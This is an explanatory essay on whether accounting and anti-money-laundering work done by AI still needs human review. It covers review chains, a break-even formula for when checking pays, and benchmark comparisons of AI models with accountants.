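# Human Review of AI in Accounting and Compliance: Whether It Is Still Needed Once the AI Is More Accurate

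## What human review does in accounting and compliance

In accounting and compliance, human review means that a person checks an entry, tax return, alert or report prepared by someone else or by software. Companies review their own books before they publish accounts, outside auditors review them again, and banks review payments that their systems flag as possible money laundering. The practice is much older than AI and began because people who kept records made mistakes and sometimes stole. Firms have begun to leave the preparation to AI systems that read invoices, assign transactions to accounts and reconcile balances, and at least one vendor has decided that its software no longer needs a person to check each result. Whether that is sensible depends on how often the software errs and what the review was meant to do.

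An imaginary company posts 50,000 entries a month to its general ledger, the master record of what it buys, sells, owns and owes. Most entries are for less than $1,000, but a few exceed $1 million. Spending one minute on each entry would take more than 830 hours a month, the full working time of about five people, so even without AI the company is unlikely to have someone study every entry.

### One invoice, from the inbox to the audit

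Suppose a supplier sends this company a $900 invoice for repairing a forklift. A clerk in accounts payable, the team that handles supplier bills, records the supplier, date, amount and tax, though at many companies software now does this. The clerk or the software then matches the invoice to the purchase order and the warehouse's confirmation that the repair took place. Next, the cost is assigned to the repairs account, which charges it against this month's profit, rather than to equipment, which would record it as an asset on the balance sheet. The warehouse manager, who ordered the work, approves the bill, and the entry posts to the ledger. Someone in treasury later releases the payment.

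Companies involve this many people in a $900 payment mostly to prevent theft. Under segregation of duties, no single person may order, record and pay for the same thing, because anyone who could do all three could invent a supplier and collect the money. Segregation of duties is one of the oldest internal controls, the procedures a company uses to try to prevent or detect errors and fraud in its records. COSO, which five American accounting and finance associations sponsor, publishes a widely used framework for such controls. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) extends segregation of duties to software by recommending that whoever can change an AI system's settings should not also approve its output. In one of its examples, a reconciliation agent posts entries by itself only when its confidence in a match exceeds a tested threshold and no policy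 exception applies. Everything else goes to a queue for a person to review, and several people must approve any change to the threshold. Otherwise one employee could lower it and let entries post without review.

At the end of each month, the company closes its books. Staff accountants compare the ledger with the bank statements, record accruals (costs the company has incurred but not yet been billed for) and look for balances that changed more than expected. The controller, who runs the accounting department, reviews this work and approves the adjustments. Jeff Seibert, whose company Digits sells accounting software, predicted in Accounting Today's *What AI will do for you in 2026* that people would do far less of the close by the end of that year but still "supervise and review".

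One of COSO's case examples shows why the month-end close matters as a check. An AI process estimated accruals from the pattern of past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process missed the change and left a month's expense out of the ledger. A reviewer approving every entry would not have caught the error, because the missing expense had no entry. The accountants found it in their month-end comparison, but the close took longer and they had to make a correction the following month.

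The controller's staff prepare the financial statements from the closed ledger. The chief financial officer reviews them, the board or its audit committee approves them, and senior executives sign them, as the law requires at many companies. At the external audit firm, junior staff then test a selection of entries against documents, a manager reviews the tests, and the engagement partner takes responsibility for the firm's opinion. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells audit software, describes a version of the audit in which AI agents assemble the evidence and auditors judge whether it is sufficient.

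The auditors will probably never look at the forklift invoice, because their opinion covers material misstatements, meaning errors or omissions large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors set the threshold by judgment, often starting from something like 5 percent of pre-tax profit, and lower it for sensitive items such as payments to directors. If the imaginary company got one small entry in a hundred wrong, it would post about 500 bad entries a month, which would total less than $500,000 even if each were wrong by its full amount. Posting a single $1 million entry twice would create a larger error. The size of each entry isn't all that matters, though, because a misconfigured system will tend to make the same mistake each time, and small errors that all point the same way could approach $6 million over a year.

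### One alert, from the monitoring system to the authorities

Banks have a similar chain of review. Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $9,500 in cash four days in a row. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting deposits to stay below that threshold is a warning sign. The bank's transaction monitoring software, which compares payments with fixed rules and with the customer's past behaviour, raises an alert. A first-level analyst checks the deposits against what the bank knows about the restaurant, then either closes the alert with a written reason or passes it to an investigator. The investigator looks at linked accounts, may ask the branch for an explanation, and drafts a narrative. A senior compliance officer reviews the draft and decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with the national financial intelligence unit, which in the United States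 is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Many banks also have a quality team that rereads a sample of the alerts the analysts closed.

If the restaurant had catered a festival that week, the alert was a false positive, an alarm about someone who did nothing wrong. A false negative is a laundered payment that raised no alarm. Tuning a system to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other. In a footnote in *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that a medical screening system tuned to find more cancers will typically flag more harmless lesions too. False positives also occur in accounting. In another of COSO's examples, a wrong currency setting caused a reconciliation system to flag a batch of matches as exceptions, which delayed the month-end close by two days.

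An analyst who reviews alerts can clear the restaurant owner but never sees the payment that the software didn't flag. Reviewers also don't see an invoice that an AI system miscodes with high confidence and posts without asking anyone. A promise that a person reviews every alert is therefore much weaker than it sounds, because it leaves out every transaction that didn't raise one.

### In the loop and on the loop

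A human in the loop must approve each AI output before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the results and can intervene, but the AI acts without waiting for approval. COSO's reconciliation agent uses both arrangements. It posts high-confidence matches automatically, under monitoring, and holds doubtful ones for approval.

Crootof and colleagues count anyone who takes part in a particular decision as in the loop, including people who merely rubber-stamp it and some whom others would place on the loop. They chose this broad definition because laws often put a person into an automated process without making sure that the person can do anything useful there. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, sort the arrangements by risk. They want a person in the loop where real-time judgment can prevent harm, and on the loop where monitoring and occasional intervention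 are enough, as in financial fraud detection. On-the-loop review suits the bank's screening work, where software passes most payments without anyone looking, but it suits the decision to file a report much less well.

In Accounting Today's *AI in accounting*, a set of interviews from 2024, accounting firms and software vendors gave quite different meanings for "human in the loop". Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG said that "everyone in our firm serves as a human in the loop", though KPMG also requires a person to review any output that it puts to business use. At RSM, a person must review and approve everything that goes to a client. A set of recommended compliance controls, for instance, passes from the user to a senior, then to a manager, director or partner. Carmel Wynkoop of Armanino described a bot that reconciles a bank account and could post the journal entry, after which a person verifies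 what it did. If the bot posts first, the person is on the loop rather than in it. Her colleague OJ Laos also counted the system's developers and trainers, and likened the label to "all natural". Fieldguide, an audit software vendor, was the strictest, because its program waits for the user to accept or reject each suggestion.

Botkeeper, a bookkeeping software company, also used the phrase literally. Its founder, Enrico Palmerino, told Accounting Today that employees at first reviewed every recommendation the software made, later only those with less than 99 percent confidence, and from April 2024 none, though fixed limits on what the software could do remained. Botkeeper shut down in February 2026. According to CFO Brew's *Why Botkeeper went out of business* (2026), Palmerino blamed consolidation among his largest clients, while people who knew the company pointed to newer competitors.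 Nobody in the article blamed the lack of human review, so the closure is poor evidence for either side. Palmerino's farewell statement claimed that the software coded more than 80 percent of transactions with 98 percent accuracy. If the vendor's own figures are right, the software would code roughly 40,000 entries a month at the imaginary company, about 800 of them incorrectly.

COSO lets "human-in-the-loop" cover everything from redoing all of the AI's work to sampling the exceptions, but it also offers a sharper test, which is whether the company relies on the AI. Suppose an AI system matches journal entries to their supporting documents. If a manager approves the postings from the AI's output alone, without anyone looking at the documents, the company relies on the AI. If the person in charge of the control redoes the matching, for all items or for a sample, and records the result, the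 company does not rely on the AI. Both companies could truthfully say they have a human in the loop.

### What the reviewer is there to do

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely say why they want a person in the loop, and list nine roles that person might play. Five jobs stand out in the work described above, and they only partly match that list.

The most obvious job of human review is catching errors. A clerk notices that $900 was entered as $9,000, or an analyst sees that an alert has confused two customers with the same name. This is the only job of review that directly concerns the kind of accuracy a track record measures. Review adds less here if software makes fewer mistakes than people and reviewers miss many of those that remain. How many they miss has to be measured.

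Reviewers also add facts that the records lack. The warehouse manager may know that the forklift broke down again the next day and that the supplier agreed to waive the bill. Crootof and colleagues call this situational correction and give the example of a doctor correcting for a risk model that assumes blood transfusions are possible when the patient refuses them. They treat such corrections as a kind of accuracy, which is reasonable because the decision improves. But a test of an invoice system usually compares its answers with the documents on file, so it misses errors caused by facts that nobody wrote down. The system could match the file every time and still pay for a repair that failed. Access to email and contracts would narrow the gap, though it is hard to say by how much.

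Human review can also deter fraud, which is not among the nine roles. The closest is the role called "friction", where a person's slowness is useful because it delays a process that could do harm quickly. Deterrence differs in that an employee who expects a colleague to look at an invoice may never submit a false one. A reviewer can deter fraud well while catching almost nothing, so deterrence is hard to measure and won't show up in a count of corrected errors. It is still needed when software replaces the clerk, because suppliers still send the bills and employees still order the work.

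Someone also has to be responsible for the AI's work. CPA Practice Advisor's *Before You Let the Agents Run the Close* recommends that every AI agent have one named human who owns its output. In INTHEBLACK, CPA Australia's magazine, a contributor proposes replacing "human-in-the-loop" with delegated authority, with a human sponsor, a financial limit and an expiry date for each agent. Neither proposal requires the responsible person to check each item, and sign-off has never required it. A chief financial officer signs the accounts without seeing every invoice. So a company could stop reviewing small entries one by one and still have someone answer for them. Crootof and colleagues consider it legitimate to hold a person responsible if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without those, the person becomes a "liability sponge", who is there only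 to take the blame. A controller who signs for 40,000 machine-coded entries with no way to test them is close to that position.

The last job of human review is to give an affected person someone to appeal to. This covers the paper's dignitary and justificatory roles, which are to treat people as more than data and to give them reasons they can dispute. The paper's cautionary example is Michigan's system for detecting unemployment insurance fraud. Without human involvement, it sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not monitor, accused people of fraud if they did not answer, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44 percent were still wrong, so review helped a great deal but left far too many errors. Appeal has limits in banking, since the law generally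 forbids a bank to tell the restaurant owner that it has reported him. He can still complain if the bank closes his account, and a supplier can call accounts payable about an unpaid bill, as long as someone there has the authority to change the answer.

Some of the remaining roles are less flattering. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people in the loop are stand-ins, there to show that something has been done about automation, whether or not it has. Others are there to keep their jobs. Accountants who defend review have a financial interest in it, as do vendors who sell its replacement. Resilience is a better reason to keep people involved. If the system fails in the last week of the quarter, someone must be able to close the books by hand, and an employee who has spent two years watching a dashboard may no longer know how.

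## The argument that a good track record makes review unnecessary

The case against human review starts from the job of catching errors. If software rarely makes a mistake, a person who checks all of its output spends nearly the whole day confirming correct answers. Advocates seldom spell the argument out, but it needs something like these premises:

1. On a given kind of work, the AI system has a low measured error rate, lower than that of the people who used to do it.
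2. The system will keep making errors at about that rate.
3. Few errors mean a small total loss.
4. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system catches few of its errors and sometimes changes a correct answer into a wrong one.
5. Review brings no other benefit large enough to justify its cost.

If all five hold, the company should let the system act by itself and use people only for exceptions, if at all. The public dispute is mostly about accuracy, but someone could accept these claims about accuracy and still keep reviewers to deter fraud, comply with a law or have a person answer for the result.

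### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

The most direct advocates sell autonomous finance software. ChatFin's *The 'Human-in-the-Loop' Fallacy* declares that "Trust is mathematical, not emotional." ChatFin wants an agent to post an entry without asking anyone when it matches an invoice to a purchase order with 99.9 percent confidence, and to ask a person when an unclear supplier name lowers the confidence to 85 percent. ChatFin also claims that keeping a person in the loop for reconciliations makes each transaction ten times as expensive, but it cites only internal studies and gives no data. A confidence score is the system's own estimate for one item, not a track record. It means little until someone has checked that about one in a thousand of the matches scored at 99.9 percent is wrong.

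*Finance AI 2026*, from Auditoria, which also sells finance agents, puts more weight on speed. It complains that if people must approve every action, a process can move only as fast as reviewers can click. Auditoria wants people to write the rules instead, including which actions an agent may take and the dollar amount above which it must ask for approval. But it concedes that "Aggregate accuracy isn't enough", and before giving an agent more authority, it wants the error rate for each kind of transaction and the cause of each error. This position is much more defensible than ChatFin's.

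Some support for this argument comes from people who don't sell finance software. In TechTarget's *Humans and AI*, Michelle Vaccaro, a doctoral student at MIT, described a study that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. She said cases in which the combination beat both were "surprisingly rare". *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop*, a 2017 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, challenges the most famous story in favour of review, that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. The article points out that this is a sample of one, that nobody counts the times a warning system worked properly, and that most business errors are recoverable. It still recommends that people help when a system is uncertain.

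Opponents of this argument often have products of their own. Accounting Today's *The AI revolution in accounting is real. So is the new risk*, a column by someone who has spent seven years building AI for accounting and audit, warns that "removing humans from the loop is the fastest way to destroy the profession". The author's main worry about accuracy is that generative AI writes equally polished text whether or not the underlying data are right, so a false audit memo looks exactly like a sound one, whereas a staff auditor would at least sound unsure.

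Finance chiefs who use these tools tend to be more cautious about autonomy than the vendors who advocate it, though they don't always oppose it. In The Daily Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, Kenneth Paqvalén, the chief financial officer of the accounting-technology company Aptitude Software, said he would want a person to approve AI-prepared journal entries before he considered more autonomy. Jake Shuster of Garner Health, which has almost 750 employees and four accountants, said that Anthropic's Claude already generates much of the company's work, from bank reconciliations to the monthly close, but he still wants his accountants to know what a good result looks like.

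Other vendors take a middle position. The product chief of Spendesk, a spending-management company, writes in TechRadar's *Why human judgement still matters in AI-powered finance* that people should set the limits and handle exceptions rather than check every transaction. Sumit Johar, chief information officer of the finance-software company BlackLine, told TechTarget that human involvement should grow with the financial, audit or regulatory risk. Neither says how much risk calls for human review, but a simple calculation can show this.

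### The break-even rule

On average, reviewing an entry that an AI system has prepared avoids a loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, where *p* is the probability that the entry is wrong, *d* is the detection rate (the share of the system's errors that a reviewer catches) and *L* is the loss from an error that nobody catches.

Review costs money in two ways. The reviewer's time costs *c*, whatever the entry turns out to be. The reviewer may also make a wrongful override, which means changing a correct entry into an incorrect one. The entry is correct with probability 1 − *p*. If reviewers wrongly change a share *o* of correct entries, at a loss of *M* each time, the average cost of overrides is (1 − *p*) × *o* × *M*. So review pays when

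*p·d·L* > (1 − *p*)·*o·M* + *c*.

Moving every term that contains *p* to the left gives *p*(*dL* + *oM*) > *oM* + *c*. The break-even error rate, above which review pays, is therefore

*p\** = (*oM* + *c*) / (*dL* + *oM*).

The elements of this argument appear in a model of accounting controls that Cushing published in 1974 and Vasarhelyi (1980) reproduced in *A Taxonomization of Internal Controls and Errors for Audit Research*. Cushing gave each control one probability of signalling an existing error and another of correcting it once signalled. The product of the two is *d*. The model also includes *o*, the probability that a control gives a false signal and nobody recognises it as false before acting on it. If the error rate before a review is *p*, the rate afterwards is *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*o*, the errors the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced.

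In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) uses this remaining error rate to derive a rule for invoices, bank statements and similar documents. Lonkar recommends review when *p* exceeds the remaining error rate plus *c*/*L*. If *L* and *M* are equal, this matches the condition above. The paper is purely theoretical and contains no measurements of systems or reviewers.

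Medicine has a similar rule. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, advised doctors to order a test only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat without testing above the upper one. Accounting has an upper threshold too, because a system can be so unreliable that a person should do the work from scratch instead of checking it.

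### Two worked cases

The numbers in these two cases are invented but plausible. At $60 an hour, $2 pays for two minutes of an accountant's time and $200 pays for three hours and 20 minutes.

| | Routine entry | Very large entry |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from an uncaught error or a wrongful override (*L* = *M*) | $500 | $5 million |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 60% | 60% |
| Wrongful override rate (*o*) | 0.2% | 0.001% |
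| Cost of a review (*c*) | $2 | $200 |
| Break-even error rate (*p\**) | about 1% | about 0.008% |

For the routine entry, *oM* is $1 and *dL* is $300, so the threshold error rate is $3 divided by $301, or about 1 percent. If the system gets 2 percent of such entries wrong, reviewing each one is justified, because a review costs just under $3 and avoids an average loss of $6. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, a review still costs about $3 but avoids an average loss of only $1.50.

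For the very large entry, *oM* is $50 and *dL* is $3 million. The threshold is $250 divided by $3,000,050, or about one error in 12,000 entries. A company with ten such entries a month would need a hundred years to process 12,000, so it could hardly show from its own records that its system was that accurate.

If ChatFin's 99.9 percent score is accurate, *p* is 0.1 percent. That is far below the threshold for a routine invoice, so ChatFin is right to call the review a waste. But it is about twelve times the threshold for a $5 million payment, which still warrants review. Lonkar points out more generally that no single confidence threshold suits fields with different losses, review costs and reviewers.

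The loss *L* usually differs from the invoice amount. If the software books a $500 repair to the wrong expense account, the money has still gone to the right supplier, and correcting the entry might cost $50. If *L* and *M* are both $50 and everything else stays as in the routine case, the threshold rises to about 7 percent. Botkeeper's claimed accuracy of 98 percent would then justify dropping review, but at $500 per error it would not. *L* is perhaps the easiest number in the rule to manipulate, because a company that wants to stop reviewing can assume that errors cost little.

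The same arithmetic helps assess a common objection to automation. In TechRadar's *Why firms are quietly rehiring staff AI was supposed to replace*, an executive of Veritas Prime, which sells payroll services, calls even a 1 percent error rate unacceptable in payroll. If a payroll error costs $2,000 in corrections, penalties and lost goodwill, the error rate above which review is worthwhile falls to about 0.5 percent, and the executive is right that a system with a 1 percent error rate needs checking. But a reviewer with the same detection and override rates as in the routine case would reduce the error rate only to about 0.6 percent. That may still be unacceptable, and the company may need a better system or a different kind of check.

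The threshold also depends on how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 30 percent of errors on routine entries instead of 60, the threshold doubles to about 2 percent. The Accounting Today column warns about polished output, and if well-written mistakes fool reviewers, then *d* is low and an ordinary read-through is worth less. The warning therefore supports comparing the output with source documents, which the column also recommends, but not having someone read the memo and approve it.

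Wrongful overrides matter most for large entries. The second case assumes that reviewers almost never change a correct $5 million entry, perhaps because a colleague must agree to the change. If they wrongly changed these entries as often as routine ones, the threshold would rise from 0.008 percent to about 0.34 percent.

### Checking everything, nothing or something

The rule compares a full review with none. Manufacturers have used a similar choice for decades. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains W. Edwards Deming's all-or-none rule, which says that a factory often minimises its costs by inspecting either every part in a delivery or none. The statistician's rule assumes that the supplier's process is stable and that someone monitors it continuously, so an AI vendor who uses it to argue against inspection has to accept continuous monitoring as well.

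A partial check can still be better than either a full check or none. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model as the reviewer of drafts written by AI. Each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error lost 10 hours, so a full check of 27 minutes saved time when the error rate exceeded 27/600, or 4.5 percent. This is the break-even rule for a reviewer who catches every error and never spoils a correct draft. In a trial with 25 defective drafts at each level of effort, one lookup caught 32 percent of them, three caught 48 percent and nine caught all of them. On those figures, a single lookup would save time once the error rate exceeded about 1.6 percent. Yet the AI reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing, switching near the point where a full check broke even.

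A human reviewer may behave differently, and the trial is too small to measure catch rates precisely. But the comparison is relevant to accounts payable, where a clerk could check only the amount and the supplier's bank details. Those two checks take seconds and cover the mistakes that are hardest to reverse after payment.

### Beating a person working alone

The main weakness in the argument from accuracy is that advocates usually begin by comparing the AI with a person working alone, whose error rate does not appear in the rule. ChatFin's article, for example, claims that AI is more reliable on repetitive tasks than a tired junior analyst late at night. That may well be true, and it is a good reason to let the software prepare the entries. Whether the analyst should then check them depends on which of the software's errors the analyst would catch, and at what cost.

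Suppose the AI gets 2 percent of 10,000 routine entries wrong, and an analyst working alone would get 5 percent wrong. The AI makes 200 errors. As a reviewer, the analyst catches 60 percent of them but introduces errors into 0.2 percent of the correct entries, so 80 errors remain and about 20 new ones appear. Review by the less accurate analyst has therefore cut the total by half, to about 100. If each error costs $500, the review avoids about $50,000 in losses and costs $20,000 in the analyst's time.

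Suppose a much better reviewer, who catches 95 percent of errors and never spoils a correct entry, checks a system that gets one entry in a thousand wrong. The 10,000 entries contain ten errors. Catching nine or ten of them avoids a loss of about $4,750, but the review still costs $20,000, so the company should give the reviewer other work.

A less accurate person can improve on a more accurate system because checking an answer against an invoice is often easier than producing it, and because people and software make different mistakes. The second reason fails when the analyst and the AI both misread the same badly designed invoice, since the analyst's check then won't catch the error. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) raises this concern about using AI to check AI, because the two may share blind spots and the second system then creates false confidence. The value of a review depends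 on the share of the first system's errors it catches, and the reviewer's general accuracy is a poor guide to that share.

The reviewer's own accuracy does matter in one arrangement, where the reviewer redoes the work and their answer always replaces the AI's. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), which tests its method on an environmental application, shows that this improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the AI on the items sent for review. With the figures above, having the analyst redo all 10,000 entries would replace 200 errors with 500. But the analyst might still be more accurate than the AI on the few hundred hardest entries, which the overall comparison would not show. In the rule, always replacing the AI's answer is equivalent to combining a high detection rate with a very high rate of wrongful overrides.

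Vaccaro's finding is therefore a reason for caution about review, but it doesn't settle whether review is needed. She compared a person and an AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone. The combination can do worse because people miss the AI's errors or because they overrule its correct answers. How often reviewers of financial work make either mistake has to be measured.

Money spent on review could also go toward better software. In a small test, *Counting the Bandages* compared a weaker AI model with an AI reviewer to a stronger model without one. Neither let any errors through in 20 packets of work, but the reviewed version cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. With no errors to compare, the test can't show which is safer, but it does show that a review can pay for itself and still cost more than another way of getting the same result.

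### What an average hides

The premise that few errors mean a small total loss is the weakest of the five. Lonkar proves that any weighted average can rank a system with a fatal weakness above one without it. Suppose reading payment amounts makes up 10 percent of a system's score. A system that gets every amount wrong and everything else right scores 90 percent, and ranks above one that gets 80 percent right on every task. A finance manager who read only the summary might buy the first system for payments, although no finance department would want it for that job.

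Less extreme versions occur in practice. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of document work from regulated finance, using mostly synthetic documents. One of the models, whose weights are public, scored 92.7 percent overall but only 31.9 percent on reconciliation, where it had to say whether a closing balance agreed with the transactions and, if not, by how much it was off. It did about as well as chance on the yes-or-no part and found the correct amount far less often. The other three models scored above 91 percent on the same task, so the weakness was specific to that model.

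An average error rate can mislead when the entries differ in size. Suppose the imaginary company's 50,000 monthly entries consist of 49,990 routine ones, on which an error costs $500, and ten very large ones, on which an error costs $5 million. The AI gets 0.5 percent of the routine entries wrong and 1 percent of the large ones. Its expected loss is about $125,000 a month on the routine entries and $500,000 on the large ones. The ten large entries therefore account for four-fifths of the expected loss but barely affect the track record, since the average error rate is about 0.5 percent with or without them.

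In most months, none of the ten large entries will be wrong, so the record will look excellent. Expected loss may also understate the danger. A company that could not survive losing $5 million should include the cost of failure in *L*, which lowers the threshold further.

CFA Institute's *Keynesian Folly* (2026), an opinion piece about financial markets, challenges the premise that the error rate will stay the same. It argues that AI needs permanent oversight because a profitable pattern disappears once enough traders exploit it. This is too strong for bookkeeping, since an electricity bill doesn't change because software has learned to read it. But bookkeeping changes for other reasons, such as new tax rules, redesigned invoices, reorganised accounts and new billing schedules, as when COSO's supplier moved from monthly to quarterly billing. Bank compliance is more like financial markets,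 because criminals adapt to whatever the bank detects.

### Applying the rule category by category

An advocate of autonomy has a good reply to the problem of averages. The company can apply the rule separately to electricity bills, payroll, foreign invoices and payments above $1 million, and end review only where the error rate is below that category's threshold. With the loss figures above, reviewing the 49,990 routine entries would cost about $150,000, including wrongful overrides, and avoid about $75,000 in losses. Reviewing the ten large ones would cost about $2,500 and avoid $300,000 in losses, so the company should review only those ten. If reviewers have time for only a fixed number of items, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* shows that they should choose those with the largest expected saving, and that each additional item then saves less than the one before.

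The reply is correct, but applying it takes far more information than one accuracy figure. For every category, the company needs an error rate based on enough checked items to be reliable, as well as the detection and override rates. Vasarhelyi notes that each control works differently on each type of error, and gives the example of batch totals, which can catch a wrong amount but not collusion among employees.

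If the software decides which entries are large and misreads $5 million as $5,000, it puts the entry in the category that nobody reviews. The company should sort entries by something the AI did not produce, such as the amount on the purchase order or the payment leaving the bank. It also needs a rule for entries that fit no category, which should probably go to a person.

Sorting by the AI's confidence has similar limits. In Ahuja's tests, when a model gave no confidence score, reviewers had to check all of its output because they had no basis for skipping any. When the model had to cite its source and state its confidence, the share they had to check fell to 49 percent, with a target of at most 1 percent errors in the final output. Ahuja set the confidence cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the rest, where 17 of 20 combinations of model and task met the target. The other three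 missed it, although their scores had looked good enough on the first half.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) gives the most complete account of what is required to authorise automation by category. Fraud software gives each payment a score, and Deng describes a method for deciding which ranges of scores the software may approve or block by itself. Analysts check a random sample that includes payments the software would otherwise handle alone. The software may handle a range alone only if the error rate in the sample, plus a margin for chance and for changes since the sample, stays below a limit. Deng also reports errors by value, because a range with few errors can still contain expensive ones.

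The data alone can't determine the margin for change. Fraud often becomes known only weeks later, through disputes and investigations, so the latest decisions have no verified outcomes yet. Deng proves that unless someone assumes a limit on how fast the error rate can change, the same past evidence is compatible with a current rate of either zero or 100 percent. A manager has to choose that limit and defend it.

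The random checks also take up analysts' time. Deng simulated the method on three public datasets, assuming, favourably, that error rates did not change. The software could handle between 67 and 84 percent of events by itself, but analysts still had to review between 24 and 46 percent because they also audited some of the automated ones. On the blockchain dataset, the software handled 81 percent of events and analysts reviewed 43 percent, so they did more reviews to audit the software's decisions than to decide the cases it left to them.

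## How AI and human accuracy compare today

To apply the break-even rule, a company needs to know how often an AI system gets a particular kind of work wrong. Exam results are a poor guide to this. OpenAI's GPT-4 averaged 85.1 percent across four accounting and tax exams in 2023, including the one for American certified public accountants (CPAs), according to *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026). But it scored 19.8 percent on the practical tasks in DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026).

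Newer models do much better and now beat accountants on some tests. But nearly all of these tests come from companies with something to sell, and only a few compared the AI with people doing the same work.

### Assigning transactions to accounts

Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* describes a 2026 test of transaction classification, which means deciding which account a payment belongs in. Digits sells an automated ledger that competes with both the accountants and the general-purpose AI models it tested. The test used 2,000 transactions from four businesses, and a panel of professional accountants decided the correct answers. The best general model got 81 percent right, or 87 percent with extra tools and context, and Digits' own product got 97.8 percent. Five general models beat the outsourced accountants. Insightful Accountant's *Digits releases latest edition of their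 Beyond the AI Hype benchmark* reports that 13 were tested.

Digits' announcement doesn't give the accountants' score. An earlier edition from January, *Beyond the AI Hype* (Hapke, Pu and colleagues, 2026), put it at 79.1 percent, also on 2,000 transactions from four businesses. The later test probably reuses this figure. If so, the best general model scored about two percentage points higher than the accountants.

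For the January edition, Digits hired 12 experienced accountants and accounting students about to graduate. In each group of three, everyone classified the same 500 transactions from one business, taking about 34 seconds per transaction. Like the AI models, they saw only a description, an amount and the company's list of accounts. For 10.4 percent of the transactions, all three people chose different accounts.

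The 79.1 percent score comes from accountants who didn't know the businesses, so it doesn't mean that a company's own bookkeeper gets one transaction in five wrong. One of the paper's examples is a $44.80 Uber ride. Some companies split travel costs by department, and a card statement doesn't show which department took the ride. A bookkeeper who works at the company could ask, or look up how the last ride was recorded. Digits' own system, which scored 97.8 percent, also uses a company's past bookkeeping. Neither edition tested accountants who had the same history.

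The ground truth may also favour Digits. The January edition used transactions from Digits' customers, and accountants reviewed the expected category for each one. If they started from the categories already in the ledger, they may have accepted some they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

The new result is also a smaller improvement than the announcement suggests. In January, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.1 percent on the full set of 17,792 transactions but 78.8 percent on the 2,000 that the accountants classified. If the later test used the same 2,000 transactions, the best general model has gone from scoring just below the accountants to just above them.

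Whether an AI's work needs review depends more on its error rate than on whether it beats accountants. The best general model beats the accountants but still gets 13 to 19 percent of transactions wrong. That is well above the earlier break-even thresholds of about 1 percent for errors costing $500 and 7 percent for errors costing $50, so it needs review in both cases. Digits' product, at 2.2 percent, needs review only when errors cost $500. But those thresholds assume that the reviewer catches 60 percent of errors, and a reviewer who knows as little about the business as these 12 people did may catch far fewer.

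### A month-end close

Classifying transactions is a small part of closing the books. Penrose's 2025 AccountingBench compared AI agents with a human CPA on the whole job, but only for one software company. Benchek and colleagues wanted a larger test. Most of them work at Mercor, which sells expert-written AI training data and built the test with Ramp, a finance-software company.

APEX-Accounting, published in July 2026, tests AI models on 160 tasks set in ten imaginary companies, which 42 accounting experts with a median of 11 years' experience helped create. Each company has accounting records, spreadsheets and PDFs as they would stand at the end of a month. The tasks cover reconciliations, data entry, explanations of differences from budget, and schedules and accruals. For each task, the model gets a short request and has to find the files it needs, 7.5 on average. Another AI model then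 grades the answer against about 14 yes-or-no criteria. In a trial, this grader agreed with the majority of three human experts on 97.1 percent of the criteria.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met 56.4 percent of the criteria, the most of nine models. It scored 59.4 percent on reconciliation and 51.0 percent on schedules and accruals, the hardest category for almost every model. But a reconciliation with half its figures right is of little use to a controller, and Fable 5 met all the criteria for a task on only 9.5 percent of its attempts.

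Each model attempted each task eight times. Pass@8 is the share of tasks that a model gets completely right at least once in eight attempts. The highest was 21.5 percent, by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Pass^8 is the share that it gets completely right all eight times, and the highest was 2.6 percent, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A high Pass@8 helps a company only if someone can review the eight answers and tell which is right. Pass^8 is much closer to measuring what a company needs from software that works unattended.

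These measures also show that the models fail consistently on particular tasks rather than at random. If each of Fable 5's attempts had an independent 9.5 percent chance of success, it would solve about 55 percent of the tasks at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.905⁸ ≈ 0.55) and almost none all eight times. It actually solved 20.1 percent at least once and 1.9 percent every time. Its successes were concentrated in a small group of tasks, and it failed all eight attempts at most of the others. On 93 of the 160 tasks, none of the nine models ever fully succeeded.

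Benchek and colleagues used an AI model to classify why 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best-performing models failed, using categories that accounting experts had helped define. In 53 of them, the model had the information it needed but reasoned badly with it. None failed because the model misused a tool. In one case, Fable 5 released a restricted balance of $15,000 because it mistook a program director's report for the donor's written authorization. Giving the model better access to files wouldn't prevent that kind of error.

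Another example shows how a reconciliation can miss an error. Muse Spark had to compare a fictional law firm's record of costs advanced for clients with the matching account in the general ledger. Both balances were zero, so the model concluded that the ledger needed no correction. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of contract attorney fees as expenses when they belonged in the account for client advances. The model had found the bills but never opened the document with instructions for recording them. An internal control that only compared the two balances would also have missed the error.

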